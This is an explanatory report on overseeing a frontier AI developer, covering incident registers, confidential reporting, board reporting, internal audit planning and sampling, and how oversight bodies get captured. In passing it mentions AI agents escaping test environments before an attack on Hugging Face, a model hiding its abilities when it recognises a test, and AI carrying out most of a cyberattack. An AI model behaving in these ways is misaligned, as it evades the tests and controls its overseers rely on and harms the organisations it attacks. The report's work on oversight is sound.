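Suppose each of the six teams holds a sixth of the developer's data, and a thief has a 1% chance a year of breaking into each store. On average, the developer loses 1% of its data a year. Moving everything to one equally well-protected store leaves that average unchanged, but a single break-in now exposes all the data. Halving the chance of a break-in at the central store halves the average loss. If the teams keep their originals and the centre holds an equally well-protected full copy, the expected exposure roughly doubles, because a thief can try either place.

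This is another reason to leave most logs with the teams and limit the central register to the facts of each incident and a link to the log. A second copy of the researchers' logs is still worth the risk. But linking to logs doesn't protect them if one stolen account can open every link, so the tiers and caps matter just as much here.

Pooling reduces customers' privacy even if no one steals the data. A customer who shares a medical problem with the consumer app may accept that software scans for misuse but still object to a risk officer reading the conversation. Software can do most of the first reading, and the register can leave out names unless an investigator needs them. Most of the loss of privacy falls on the wrongly flagged customers in the earlier example, up to 2,000 a day, which is another reason to reduce false alarms.

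### Concerns that staff raise in confidence

People often know about a problem that no monitor has flagged. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff who know of a problem may have a boss who wants them to keep quiet, as happened at Wells Fargo.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may flag a possible misalignment incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation. These leaders understand the models, so they are the right people to assess most reports. But they should not assess a report that they themselves ignored an earlier warning or approved a weak safeguard, so the example developer needs another channel to internal audit or the board committee.

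With a confidential channel, the recipient knows who sent the report and can ask them questions, but promises not to pass on their name. An anonymous channel protects the reporter better, but the investigator may be unable to proceed if the report leaves out which model or which day it concerns. A mailbox that lets both sides exchange messages without revealing the reporter's name partly solves this problem. The developer can offer a confidential channel alongside the anonymous one that California requires.

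Neither can fully protect someone whose knowledge identifies her. If only three people understand the biological weapons tests, a detailed complaint about those tests must have come from one of the three. The recipient can sometimes disguise the source by ordering a routine check that covers several teams, or by using direct access to find the same evidence in the logs.

The charter should set time limits here too, perhaps two working days to acknowledge a concern and 30 days to explain what came of it. Nobody accused in a report should handle it or learn who sent it. The committee should see how many reports arrived and what happened to them, but a quarter with few reports is hard to interpret, because staff may have had no concerns or may not have trusted the channel. An anonymous survey asking whether people saw something worrying and kept it to themselves would help distinguish the two.

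### What the board committee should see

A quarterly report is too slow for serious warnings. In the Hugging Face case, 46 days passed between the first observation in late May and the start of the break-in on 11 July. A committee that met every three months would have had only about an even chance of meeting in that time. The committee therefore needs a separate notice for each critical or serious incident, as set out in the table of severity levels, and a regular report for everything else.

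That regular report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose the example developer had 40 incidents in a quarter. The teams closed 38 of them in an average of three days, and the report gives that figure. The other two have been open for 60 and 80 days, and the average excludes them because they have no closing date. Counting their days so far would raise the average to 6.4 days, but the directors would still need a list of the open incidents to see what is wrong.

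| Open problem | Level | Days open | Owner | What is holding it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agents' monitor misses an estimated five in six cases of misuse | Serious | 80 | Head of product | The team has asked for more reviewers |
| Researchers can delete entries from their own logs | Serious | 60 | Head of research | The research and security teams disagree about who should pay |

The report should also show the objections that executives overruled, the alerts nobody reviewed in time, and the places the body cannot see, such as a model that a customer hosts. Averages are still useful for showing trends, since a rise in the average time between an event and its discovery, for instance, suggests that the monitors are falling behind.

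Directors also need time and help to use the information they receive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices for the board, is made up of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee, before the attack on Hugging Face, about the earlier escapes from test environments. The critics want OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response. The example developer could answer both questions from its incident register if each entry recorded when the committee was told and what it decided.

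## Planning and carrying out audits across the teams

The board committee can rely on the incident register only if someone has checked its entries against what happened. At the example developer, internal audit does this checking. It stays out of the reporting chain and consists of a chief audit executive and four auditors. Five people can't check everything six teams do, so their choice of what to check matters a lot.

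### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett starts from five problems in governing frontier AI. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may not notice them until long after release. Nobody can reliably prevent a released model from causing harm. Models spread quickly because people copy them, steal them or publish them openly. Their risks are hard to estimate because many have no precedent. Finally, he found in 2024, based on public information, that developers mostly did not follow established practice in risk governance and did not seem to have internal audit.

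Auditors can do little about the first three problems directly. Schuett's argument concerns the last two, and he claims three benefits.

Internal audit can find risk management practices that don't work. The main example is the safety tests that developers run on their models. These tests may mislead for four reasons. A developer may never test for some ability. Results from a laboratory may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model are often the same people who built it and want to release it. Most tests record only how a model behaves, so a model that recognised a test could hide what it can do.

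The first and third of these are ordinary audit work. An auditor can ask how the company chose its tests and compare the raw results with the summary that executives saw. The other two are unsolved research problems, and auditors are unlikely to do better at them than the researchers. Schuett also suggests that auditors join discussions of test results and challenge biased readings. At the example developer, the central risk team does that before a launch, and the auditors should not take part.

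Internal audit also gives the board better information. Schuett cites OpenAI, whose directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important facts from them. He admits it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

The third benefit is that whistleblowers have a contact they can trust. Auditors do not answer to the managers a whistleblower may accuse, and they work inside the company, so an engineer can show them secret material without leaking it.

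Schuett weighs this against the friction that audits cause. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are expensive too: Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weaker evidence for audits than it seems, because an audit of risk management might well have missed a few wrong answers in a demonstration.

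Auditors also have to be good at the job, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Even able people will lack an established method, because IT auditors' methods don't cover problems such as unexpected abilities, and best practice in AI safety is itself unsettled. (Managers may also win the auditors over, which is a separate problem.)

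The studies Schuett cites from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Much of this evidence is correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to have both. His strongest argument, which doesn't depend on this evidence, is that a company that never checks its safety tests and procedures will probably not learn that some of them don't work.

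### From risks to a list of possible audits

Gomez and colleagues adapt auditors' usual procedure to AI developers. The auditors first learn what the company is trying to do, what it has promised and how much risk its board accepts. They then rate the main risks by likelihood and impact, and list everything they could audit. The board approves a plan that covers part of the list. The auditors test what the plan covers, report what they find, and check that someone fixes any problems.

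The ratings may be unreliable. In the sample risk register that Gomez and colleagues provide, misuse of an unreleased model by the company's own staff is rated 8, the lowest of five risks, while the highest is rated 15. But the date of that risk's last assessment is blank. A low rating without an assessment is a guess, and a plan based on it would direct auditors away from a risk that nobody has examined. The Institute of Internal Auditors tells auditors to rely on management's information about risks only after concluding that the company's risk management works.

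Gomez and colleagues derive audits from risks by tracing how each harm could happen and marking the points where a control should stop it. Suppose a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. Five controls could have stopped this, and each is something to audit: discovering the model's hacking ability before release, deciding not to release the model, blocking the harmful answers, noticing the criminal's pattern of use, and responding quickly once the attack began.

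At the example developer, all six teams share the same tests for dangerous abilities and the same incident response, but each team has its own release decisions, filters and monitoring. That makes 20 possible audits for this one risk, two of the shared controls and three for each team. At five audits a year, the auditors would need four years to finish, and the first results would be out of date by then. They can shorten the list by examining one control across all six teams at once, which also shows whether a team has quietly dropped a common standard.

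### Auditing models, systems and governance

The five controls in the hospital example fall into three groups, which differ in how much an audit costs and how long its results stay valid.

| What the audit examines | A typical question | Cost and friction | How fast findings go stale | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the filters still block harmful answers when someone attacks them? | High: needs scarce specialists and may mean repeating tests before a release | Fast, as attackers find new methods and the model changes | Whether a thief could steal the weights |
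| The surrounding systems | Does the monitoring raise alerts that staff can act on? | Medium: ordinary IT auditors can do much of it | More slowly | How often attacks on the model succeed |
| Governance | Did the right people decide on the release, with the right information? | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Slowest | Whether any technical safeguard works |

These ratings are from Gomez and colleagues, who warn against relying on governance audits alone, though their low cost makes them tempting. An auditor who read only Equifax's documents in 2017 would have been fairly satisfied, because the credit-reporting company had risk registers and written procedures for incidents. But it had not fixed a known weakness in its software, which intruders used to steal customers' data.

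The claim that governance findings last longest is less certain at a company that often reorganises. Gomez and colleagues themselves mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025 and that new departments can deviate from established procedures. If the example developer merges two teams in May, a February audit of who approves their launches is out of date.

### Who does the auditing

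A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or keep a small internal team and bring in specialists. Gomez and colleagues prefer the last arrangement, known as co-sourcing.

Auditors employed by the developer learn how its systems work, can follow a repair for months, and keep sensitive material inside the company. Outsiders may still think the company is judging its own work. Perhaps partly for this reason, Anthropic had METR review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. An outside firm brings tested methods and can start quickly, but it knows less about the products, may hope to sell the company other services, and needs access to material that the developer would rather not share. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by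 2024.

Co-sourcing lets the chief audit executive restrict the most sensitive evidence to her own staff. Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR's review, in which METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect much of the underlying evidence. This is safer for the developer's secrets, but a reviewer who sees only answers will have trouble spotting a wrong one. If the outside specialist can't see the evidence, an internal auditor should check a few of the answers against it. The two also need to agree in advance on who is responsible for the findings, or each may expect the other to make sure the problems are fixed.

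The Institute of Internal Auditors also allows an expert from elsewhere in the company to join an audit as a guest, which suits a company with six deployment teams. For example, an engineer from the consumer app team could help audit the coding agents team, because she knows the model well and has no stake in that team's work. But if an engineer from the coding agents team audits her team the following year, the two may go easy on each other. The chief audit executive can reduce this risk by avoiding such swaps and having her own staff draw the conclusions.

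### How often to audit

Across industries, auditors usually review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. Gomez and colleagues accept the yearly audit as a baseline but doubt it is enough for the fastest-changing areas. Using a figure from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that major models are released roughly 110 days apart, which means about three come out between annual audits.

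Audits every three or six months would give more current findings, but they are rare even in high-risk industries because each takes weeks and takes up the audited team's time. Suppose every four auditor-days take one day of that team's time. An audit of 100 auditor-days then takes 25 days of the team's time, and a quarterly schedule takes 100 days a year, or nearly half a year's work for one engineer. That engineer may well be the one who would otherwise be fixing the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve frequent audits for the highest-risk areas or for the period after a serious incident, when the board needs to know whether a repair is working.

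An unscheduled review can deal with a sudden problem in six to eight weeks. It gives only limited assurance, meaning the auditors do less testing and claim less confidence. It also tends to happen when the team is busiest with the incident that prompted it.

In continuous auditing, software runs the auditors' checks continually, for example by confirming each night that every team's logs are complete. This spares the teams repeated requests for documents and finds faults within a day. However, the software is expensive to build, collects a lot of sensitive data in one place, and must itself be audited. If the teams start relying on the nightly check to find missing logs, the auditors also end up running one of the controls they are supposed to audit. Each team should therefore have its own check, which the auditors' software then tests.

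How often to revise the plan is a separate decision that requires far fewer resources, mostly the chief audit executive's time. The Institute requires a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, but Gomez and colleagues show that risks can change faster than that. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with regular updates the minimum for a frontier developer.

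### One year at the example developer

The example developer's four auditors each have about 150 days a year for audit work after holidays, training and meetings, so the chief audit executive has about 600 days to divide among the teams. She scores each team from 1 to 5 on how likely an important control is to fail and from 1 to 5 on how much harm could follow, then multiplies the two scores.

| Use of the auditors' time | Score | Days | Reason |
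|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments: containment | 4 × 5 = 20 | 100 | Filters are off, and an agent that escapes can attack other companies |
| Coding agents: monitoring | 4 × 4 = 16 | 100 | The monitor misses an estimated five in six cases of misuse |
| Internal research use: access and logs | 4 × 4 = 16 | 80 | Researchers can delete entries from their own logs |
| API: misuse controls | 3 × 4 = 12 | 80 | The developer seldom knows who is behind a request |
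| Consumer app | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 | See below |
| Business and government contracts | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | See below |
| Release decisions in all six teams | Not scored | 70 | One standard applies to everyone |
| Retesting earlier repairs | Not scored | 60 | Teams sometimes report repairs that don't work |
| Reserve for incidents and requests | Not scored | 90 | Something will happen that the plan did not foresee |
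| Quarterly updates to the plan | Not scored | 20 | New models and new products change the scores |

It is better to use the 360 audit days to examine four teams properly, and be open about leaving out the other two, than to spread them across all six. Sharing the days in proportion to the teams' scores would look fairer, but the contracts team would get only 36. The audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan take 80 to 100 days each, so 36 days would probably allow only some interviews and a report that reassured people without a thorough examination.

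The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the chief audit executive to tell the board and senior management why a high-risk area is missing from the plan. It also advises her to list the audits she would do next if she had more staff, so that the directors can see what their budget leaves undone. Here, that list would start with an 80-day audit of the contracts team, which would take about half of an additional auditor's year.

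The consumer app is fairly easy to leave out because the central risk team already rereads a sample of the alerts that the app's reviewers close, and the audit of release decisions will cover the app's launches. Auditors may rely on other people's checks, but the Institute holds them responsible for the conclusion, so they should reread a few of the same alerts themselves. An assurance map, which is a table of risks and the people who check them, would show whether anyone is also checking the app's filters.

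Leaving out the contracts team is harder to defend. Its likelihood score is 2 because it has reported few incidents, but some of its customers host the model themselves, and the developer can't see what they do with it. If the true likelihood were 4, the team would score 16, the same as the coding agents. The chief audit executive could use 15 days of her reserve to find out what the contracts allow the developer to see, then rescore the team. The remaining 75 days would cover two seven-week reviews by a single auditor if something goes wrong elsewhere.

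The scores are crude. A failure with a harm score of 5 may be a thousand times worse than one with a 4, and multiplying the scores hides that difference. They are good enough to start a discussion about priorities, but the directors should feel free to override them.

### Testing what people do

An audit checks whether a control would work if everyone followed it, and then whether it works in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against stopping after the first check. Boeing had documented procedures, but the audits found that people systematically failed to follow them.

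Their examples of practical tests can be used almost as they stand. An auditor can look for cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a launch. If she finds none in a year, every launch may have been safe, or the framework may have no effect, and she has to read the records to tell which. She can look for launches that went ahead while a written objection was still open. She can also check whether the model the company released is the version that passed the safety tests by comparing their digital fingerprints. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

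The Institute wants evidence good enough for another competent person to repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. If the auditors can't get it, perhaps because the security team won't let them see certain logs, they should claim only limited assurance and say why.

### How many records to check

In the audit of release decisions, the auditors estimate how often a team launches something without the required tests and approvals. They can't read every file, so they check a random sample.

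If 5% of the company's release records are faulty, the chance that 60 randomly chosen records are all sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A random sample of 60 therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty record.

An audit of sixty records, ten from each of six teams, can miss a problem confined to one team. Suppose five teams keep perfect records and 10% of the sixth team's records are faulty. Only the ten records from the sixth team can reveal the problem, and the chance that all ten are sound is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the auditors will find it only 65% of the time. To reach 95%, they need 29 records from that team (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). Since they don't know which team has the problem, they need 29 from each, or 174 in all.

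| Sample | Chance of finding a 5% failure rate across the company | Chance of finding a 10% failure rate in one team |
|---|---|---|
| 60 records from the whole company | 95% | 64%, if the teams are equally large |
| 10 from each team | 95% | 65% |
| 29 from each team | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 29 from each of the two riskiest teams | 95% | 95% if it is one of those two, otherwise nil |

If the careless team is small and makes only 2% of the company's releases, a random sample of 60 will contain about one of its records, and the first row's chance of finding the problem falls to 11%.

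A clean result from ten records is also weak evidence. A team that failed 26% of the time would still produce ten sound records in a row one time in 20. An auditor who reports that all six teams passed, on ten records each, has shown that the company as a whole probably fails less than 5% of the time, but very little about any one team. The Institute advises auditors to write down the sample size when they plan the audit, and to note whether they can extend the result to all the records.

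If a record takes an hour and a half to check, 60 records take 12 working days and 174 take about 35. The extra 23 days fit within the 70 that the plan allows. Auditors can check fewer records for small teams. If a team made only 40 releases and four were faulty, checking 21 records would be enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. Software can also check every record for simple faults, such as a missing signature or a test dated after the launch, which leaves the auditors free to judge whether the tests were any good.

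All these figures assume that an auditor recognises every faulty record she sees. If she misses one in five, she needs 36 records per team instead of 29. The figures also assume that every release has a record. A launch that skipped the procedure entirely may have no record, and a sample drawn from the records would then miss it. Such launches are the worst cases, so the auditors should draw their sample from the computer system that carries out the releases and then ask for the matching records.

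### One finding, from evidence to closure

In March, the auditors check 29 releases by the coding agents team. In five, the tested version's fingerprint doesn't match the released version's. The team shows that one mismatch is a clerical error, which leaves four. Four mismatches are enough to show that the control sometimes fails, but too few to estimate precisely how often.

The Institute suggests that auditors record, for each finding, what should happen, what did happen, why, what could result and how serious it is. The final report also has to name the people responsible for fixing the problem and give a date.

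| Part of the finding | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| What should happen | The team tests the exact version that it releases |
| What happened | In 4 of 29 releases, the team changed the version after testing it |
| Cause | Engineers make late fixes, and the release software accepts any passing test report |
| Possible effect | A late fix could disable the permission prompt without anyone noticing |
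| Seriousness | High |
| Repair | The release software will block any version that does not match its test report |
| Owner and date | Head of product, 30 June |

The team first offers to add a reminder to its checklist. The auditors answer that busy engineers would overlook it, so the team proposes the block instead. Managers remain responsible for the fix, so the auditors judge only whether a proposed fix is enough and leave the engineering to the team.

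On 30 June the head of product marks the repair as done. An auditor tries to release a mismatched version in a copy of the system, and the software blocks it. She has tested only one route on one day, but she could close the finding now, as Services Australia did within a month with a recommendation from its own auditors. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, advises auditors to decide beforehand how to report repairs that a team has completed but the auditors still need to test over time. The example developer marks such a repair "done, not confirmed".

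At the end of September the auditor checks all 24 releases since the repair. The 21 ordinary releases match, but two of the three emergency releases don't, because emergency releases go through a separate route that bypasses the block. The repair has therefore failed its retest. The auditors share some of the blame, since they could have tested both routes in an afternoon in June.

The auditor reopens the finding and keeps the original date, so the board committee will see a serious problem that is three months overdue. A new finding dated September would have made the problem look new. The head of product says that his engineers are busy with a launch and can connect the emergency route by 30 November. The Institute's standards require the auditors to get an explanation for such a delay and discuss it with the chief audit executive, who decides whether management has accepted more risk than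 the company tolerates by waiting. She thinks it has, and takes the matter to the committee. Until the repair is ready, the committee has the central risk team approve every emergency release by hand.

In December the auditor tries mismatched versions on both routes, and the software blocks them. She then waits for 29 new releases, enough that a 10% failure rate would probably have shown up. At eight releases a month, this takes nearly four months. By the end of March all 32 new releases match. Only four of them were emergency releases, so for the emergency route she relies more on her direct attempts to get past the block. A second auditor reviews the file and closes the finding, a year after the first auditor opened it.

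Most findings don't need this much work. The Institute lets auditors decide how closely to follow up based on the risk, so for a minor finding they might accept a screenshot or retest only a sample. ACCA also asks who in internal audit may close an action. At the example developer, a team can mark its own repair as done, but only an auditor can close the action.

The committee should report the repairs that teams mark as done separately from those the auditors have confirmed. Suppose 20 repairs fell due during the year and the teams marked 16 as done. The auditors retested ten of the 16, and seven passed. The committee should then report that the teams marked 80% of the repairs as done and that the auditors have confirmed 35%.

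## How the body is captured and how to prevent it

The board committee can believe that 35% figure only if the auditors were willing to fail a repair. An auditor who hopes to work for the head of product one day might have passed two or three more repairs. She would then be partly captured, since her work would serve the people she oversees. Capture usually happens without a bribe, when an overseer has several ordinary reasons to go easy on a team and no strong reason not to.

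### Six routes to capture

The most direct route to capture is control of pay and promotion. If the chief executive sets the bonus of the person who heads the central risk team, that person knows that blocking a launch may reduce it. One sign of capture is that findings become milder between the draft and the final report. Suppose management's comments changed the ratings of 12 findings in a year, and 11 of the 12 went down. If ratings were as likely to rise as to fall, 11 or more would go down only about one time in 300. Managers rarely complain that a rating is too low, so this isn't proof of pressure. The committee should ask what new evidence management supplied for each of the 11.

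Career incentives can also capture the body without anyone in charge intending it. Many overseers at an AI developer are engineers, and most engineering jobs are in the teams they oversee. A reviewer might go easy on the coding agents team because she may want a job there later, even if it hasn't offered her one. One way to check for this is to compare the ratings that reviewers gave a team in the year before they joined it with the ratings their colleagues gave it.

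Some overseers depend on the deployment teams for data and expertise, and their reports then start to repeat the wording and charts of the teams' slides. To check for this, the committee can ask how many of a report's conclusions rest on data the body collected itself.

Capture through shared belief in the mission is harder to spot. Some people join a frontier developer because they think the world is safer if their company stays ahead of less careful rivals. An overseer who believes this will see delay itself as dangerous. The sign of capture is that she accepts a failed test because a competitor would otherwise release something worse. That argument may be right, but her job is to tell executives and directors whether the product passed, and they should weigh the argument themselves.

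A reviewer who owns company shares has a financial interest in the launches she reviews. If she holds $2 million in shares and a launch raises their price by 3%, she gains $60,000. An accident would cost her money too, but she may have sold by then, and the price reflects only the harm the company expects to pay for. If this affects her judgement, objections will become rarer in the months before employees can sell.

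Finally, a company that can't persuade an overseer can reorganise her team. It can merge the team with another, give her a new superior or move her best people to a product team. Companies often reorganise for good reasons, but a reorganisation soon after an unwelcome finding is suspicious, especially if it leaves open findings without an owner.

### Tirole's model of collusion

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models the kind of capture that most resembles a bribe. A principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent. The principal sees the results but not the conditions in which the agent worked. If conditions were easy, the agent wants the principal to think they were hard, because he can then earn the same pay with less effort. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of the true conditions, and she can hide that proof but can't forge it.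 The agent therefore offers her part of his gain if she reports that she found nothing.

To prevent this deal, the principal has to pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the proof as the agent could pay her for hiding it:

r ≥ k·B

Here r is the supervisor's reward for revealing the proof, B is what the agent gains from her silence, and k is the share of that gain he can pass on to her. In Tirole's original model he can pass on all of it, so k is 1. Later versions let k be smaller, since the recipient of a secret favour often gains less than the giver gives up. Tirole also shows that the principal does at least as well by preventing secret deals as by tolerating them, because an open contract can pay the supervisor whatever the secret deal would have paid.

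At the example developer, the board is the principal, the coding agents team is the agent and a reviewer in the central risk team is the supervisor. Suppose the team will share $400,000 in bonuses if a launch goes ahead on time, and the reviewer has proof of a serious fault. The team can't give her cash, but it can promise her a good job, which is worth half the bonuses, or $200,000, to her. The board would have to offer her the same amount to reveal the fault. If she finds such proof in one launch in ten, the reward costs an average of $20,000 per launch. It is worth paying if a hidden fault does $1 million of damage, because revealing these faults saves an average of $100,000 per launch.

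But a $200,000 reward would tempt a real reviewer to call minor faults serious. Tirole's supervisor can't forge proof, but a real reviewer has to judge how serious a fault is. It is better to make her silence less valuable. The board can also recheck her work, since the penalty she expects for hiding proof adds to the reward as a reason to report it. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

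| Change | Team's gain from silence | Share it can pass on | Expected penalty for hiding proof | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | 50% | 0 | $200,000 |
| The reviewer may not join the team for two years | $400,000 | 10% | 0 | $40,000 |
| Launch bonuses are halved | $200,000 | 10% | 0 | $20,000 |
| Someone rechecks one case in five, with a $100,000 penalty | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 | 0 |

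In the last row, three moderate measures replace a reward that no sensible board would offer. The figures are invented, but the measures would still reinforce each other if the figures were different.

### Capture without a deal

The team might also approach the reviewer before she has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A reviewer who never looks has no proof to hide, so rechecking her reports will expose her only if the rechecker goes back to the logs. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, which is another argument for direct access to the logs.

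Tirole also assumes that the supervisor can prove what it knows. Much of what a safety reviewer knows is only an impression, for example that a team rushed its tests. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort study a supervisor with such "soft" information in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*. The best contract matches one from a simple model with provable, or "hard", information, except that the cost of colluding depends on factors such as the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision. Tirole's assumption therefore matters less than it first seems.

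A more serious gap is that Tirole's supervisor always knows when she is hiding something. Two reviewers might read the same strange log, which is three times as likely if the product has a fault as if it doesn't. One thought beforehand that a fault was 20% likely and now puts the chance at 43%. The other trusts the team and started at 2%, so she now puts it at 6%. If reviewers raise a finding whenever the chance is above 25%, only the first will do so. The second has reasoned correctly and hidden nothing, so a bonus for honesty would not help.

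The model also assumes that the principal wants the truth. If the directors want the launch as much as the team does, they have no reason to pay for reports of bad news.

### Reporting to the board can soften a finding

Even directors who want the truth may not get it. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, some of whom reported to management and others to the board's audit committee. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee, so they gave lower ratings of the fraud risk. This conflicts with the usual reason for having auditors report to the board, which is that it makes them more candid.

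The result probably carries over fairly well to a developer's internal auditors, since they would be the same kind of employee with the same two audiences. However, a high fraud rating comes close to accusing a colleague of a crime, which is more personal than a high rating for a weak misuse filter. The result also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction*, tested how the reporting line and auditors' career prospects interact. Where internal audit was a route into management, auditors gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted when they reported to senior management than when they reported to the committee. This supports the usual view. But the auditors also gave the committee more favourable investment recommendations than they gave management, which Hoos and colleagues had not expected.

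Together, the experiments suggest that a reporting line to the board is useful but that auditors may soften what they tell the directors. Before auditors draft anything for the committee, the example developer could have them record each rating in a file they can't edit afterward. The directors could then see whether a rating had changed since it was recorded and ask about it. They should also treat an auditor well when she brings bad news, because her colleagues will notice if they don't.

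### Internal audit as a route into management

Large companies commonly use internal audit to train future managers. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, cite an Institute of Internal Auditors report finding that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move auditors into operational management. They interviewed 11 chief audit executives and two audit committee chairs about the practice, then tested what they heard against company data. Companies that moved auditors into management in this way had significantly lower financial reporting quality.

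The interviews also suggested ways to limit the damage, and the data supported several of them. The effect was smaller where internal audit kept the same leaders or the audit committee supervised it closely. Oversight by management also helped, but that is less reassuring if the concern is that auditors want to please management.

Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training*, found that external auditors regarded internal auditors on their way into management as less objective and relied less on their work. Companies that moved internal auditors into management also paid higher audit fees. These findings concern internal auditors' reputation more than their conduct, but reputation matters to a developer that wants outsiders to accept its internal findings.

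Both studies are about finance, where detailed rules define what a correct report looks like. A safety reviewer has more room for judgement, so hopes of a product job could influence her more. On the other hand, companies that rotate auditors may differ from the rest in other ways, which Christ and colleagues' data can't fully rule out. Rotation also has benefits. Someone who has spent two years finding faults in monitors will probably build better ones when she joins a product team.

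### Skill and independence

An independent auditor is of little use if she can't recognise a fault. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) used confidential survey data on 617 American companies from 2000 to 2009, with 1,398 yearly observations. He scored each company's internal audit on qualities such as experience, training, size and its relationship with the audit committee. He compared these scores with credible allegations that executives had intentionally broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery.

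Companies with better internal audit had less misconduct, even after Ege allowed for the quality of the board, audit committee and external auditor. In his summary for the Institute of Internal Auditors, a company one standard deviation above average in internal audit quality was 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct, against a base rate of 9.9%. His dissertation gives 0.5 points against a base rate of 1.6%. The relative reductions are closer than the absolute ones, at about 24% in the summary and 30% in the dissertation.

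When he split quality into competence and objectivity, only competence was linked to less misconduct. After a scandal, companies hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors, but their auditors' objectivity changed no more than it did at similar companies.

Independence may still matter, because surveys record formal arrangements, which may not reflect how a company works. Ege quotes an audit committee member who said that the head of internal audit "technically" reports to the committee's chair, but "in reality, he reports to the CEO." The study also counts only misconduct that was discovered. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) emphasises that competence and independence are important in combination, which is more plausible than the view that only one of them matters.

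If an AI developer staffs the body with loyal outsiders who can't read the coding agents' logs, they would depend on the team for explanations. The team might therefore capture the body faster than it would capture one staffed with engineers.

### The Gujarat trial

The studies so far show that capture is plausible but offer less evidence on how to prevent it. The best evidence on prevention comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to the new system.

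In the old system, a plant paid around $480 for an audit, less than it usually cost to measure the pollution properly. Some auditors presumably took few measurements or none. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard for airborne particles, and most of their readings fell just below the limit. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were above the limit.

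| Feature | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 |
| Rechecks | Little oversight | Engineers remeasured a random 20% of readings, usually within weeks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, higher pay for auditors whose readings matched the rechecks |

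Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The plants responded by polluting less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

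The old system's safeguards evidently weren't enough. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, but the auditor's income still depended on the plant.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't isolate each one's effect, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked her work. They cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

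The trial is also evidence about whether auditors can be captured without a deal. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, suggest that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Changing the auditors' incentives had more effect than it would have if such involvement were the only problem. But some false reports remained, even though the auditors in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded safety engineer spends every day with her team.

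How much of this applies to a developer's own staff depends on the task. A deployment team can't hire a cheaper reviewer, as a plant could, but its managers may be able to reward a lenient one later. Pollution also has a true value that a second person can measure ten days later. The closest equivalent at the example developer is deciding whether a flagged session was real misuse, because someone else can reread the session and compare answers. It is harder to recheck whether a set of tests was thorough enough for a release.

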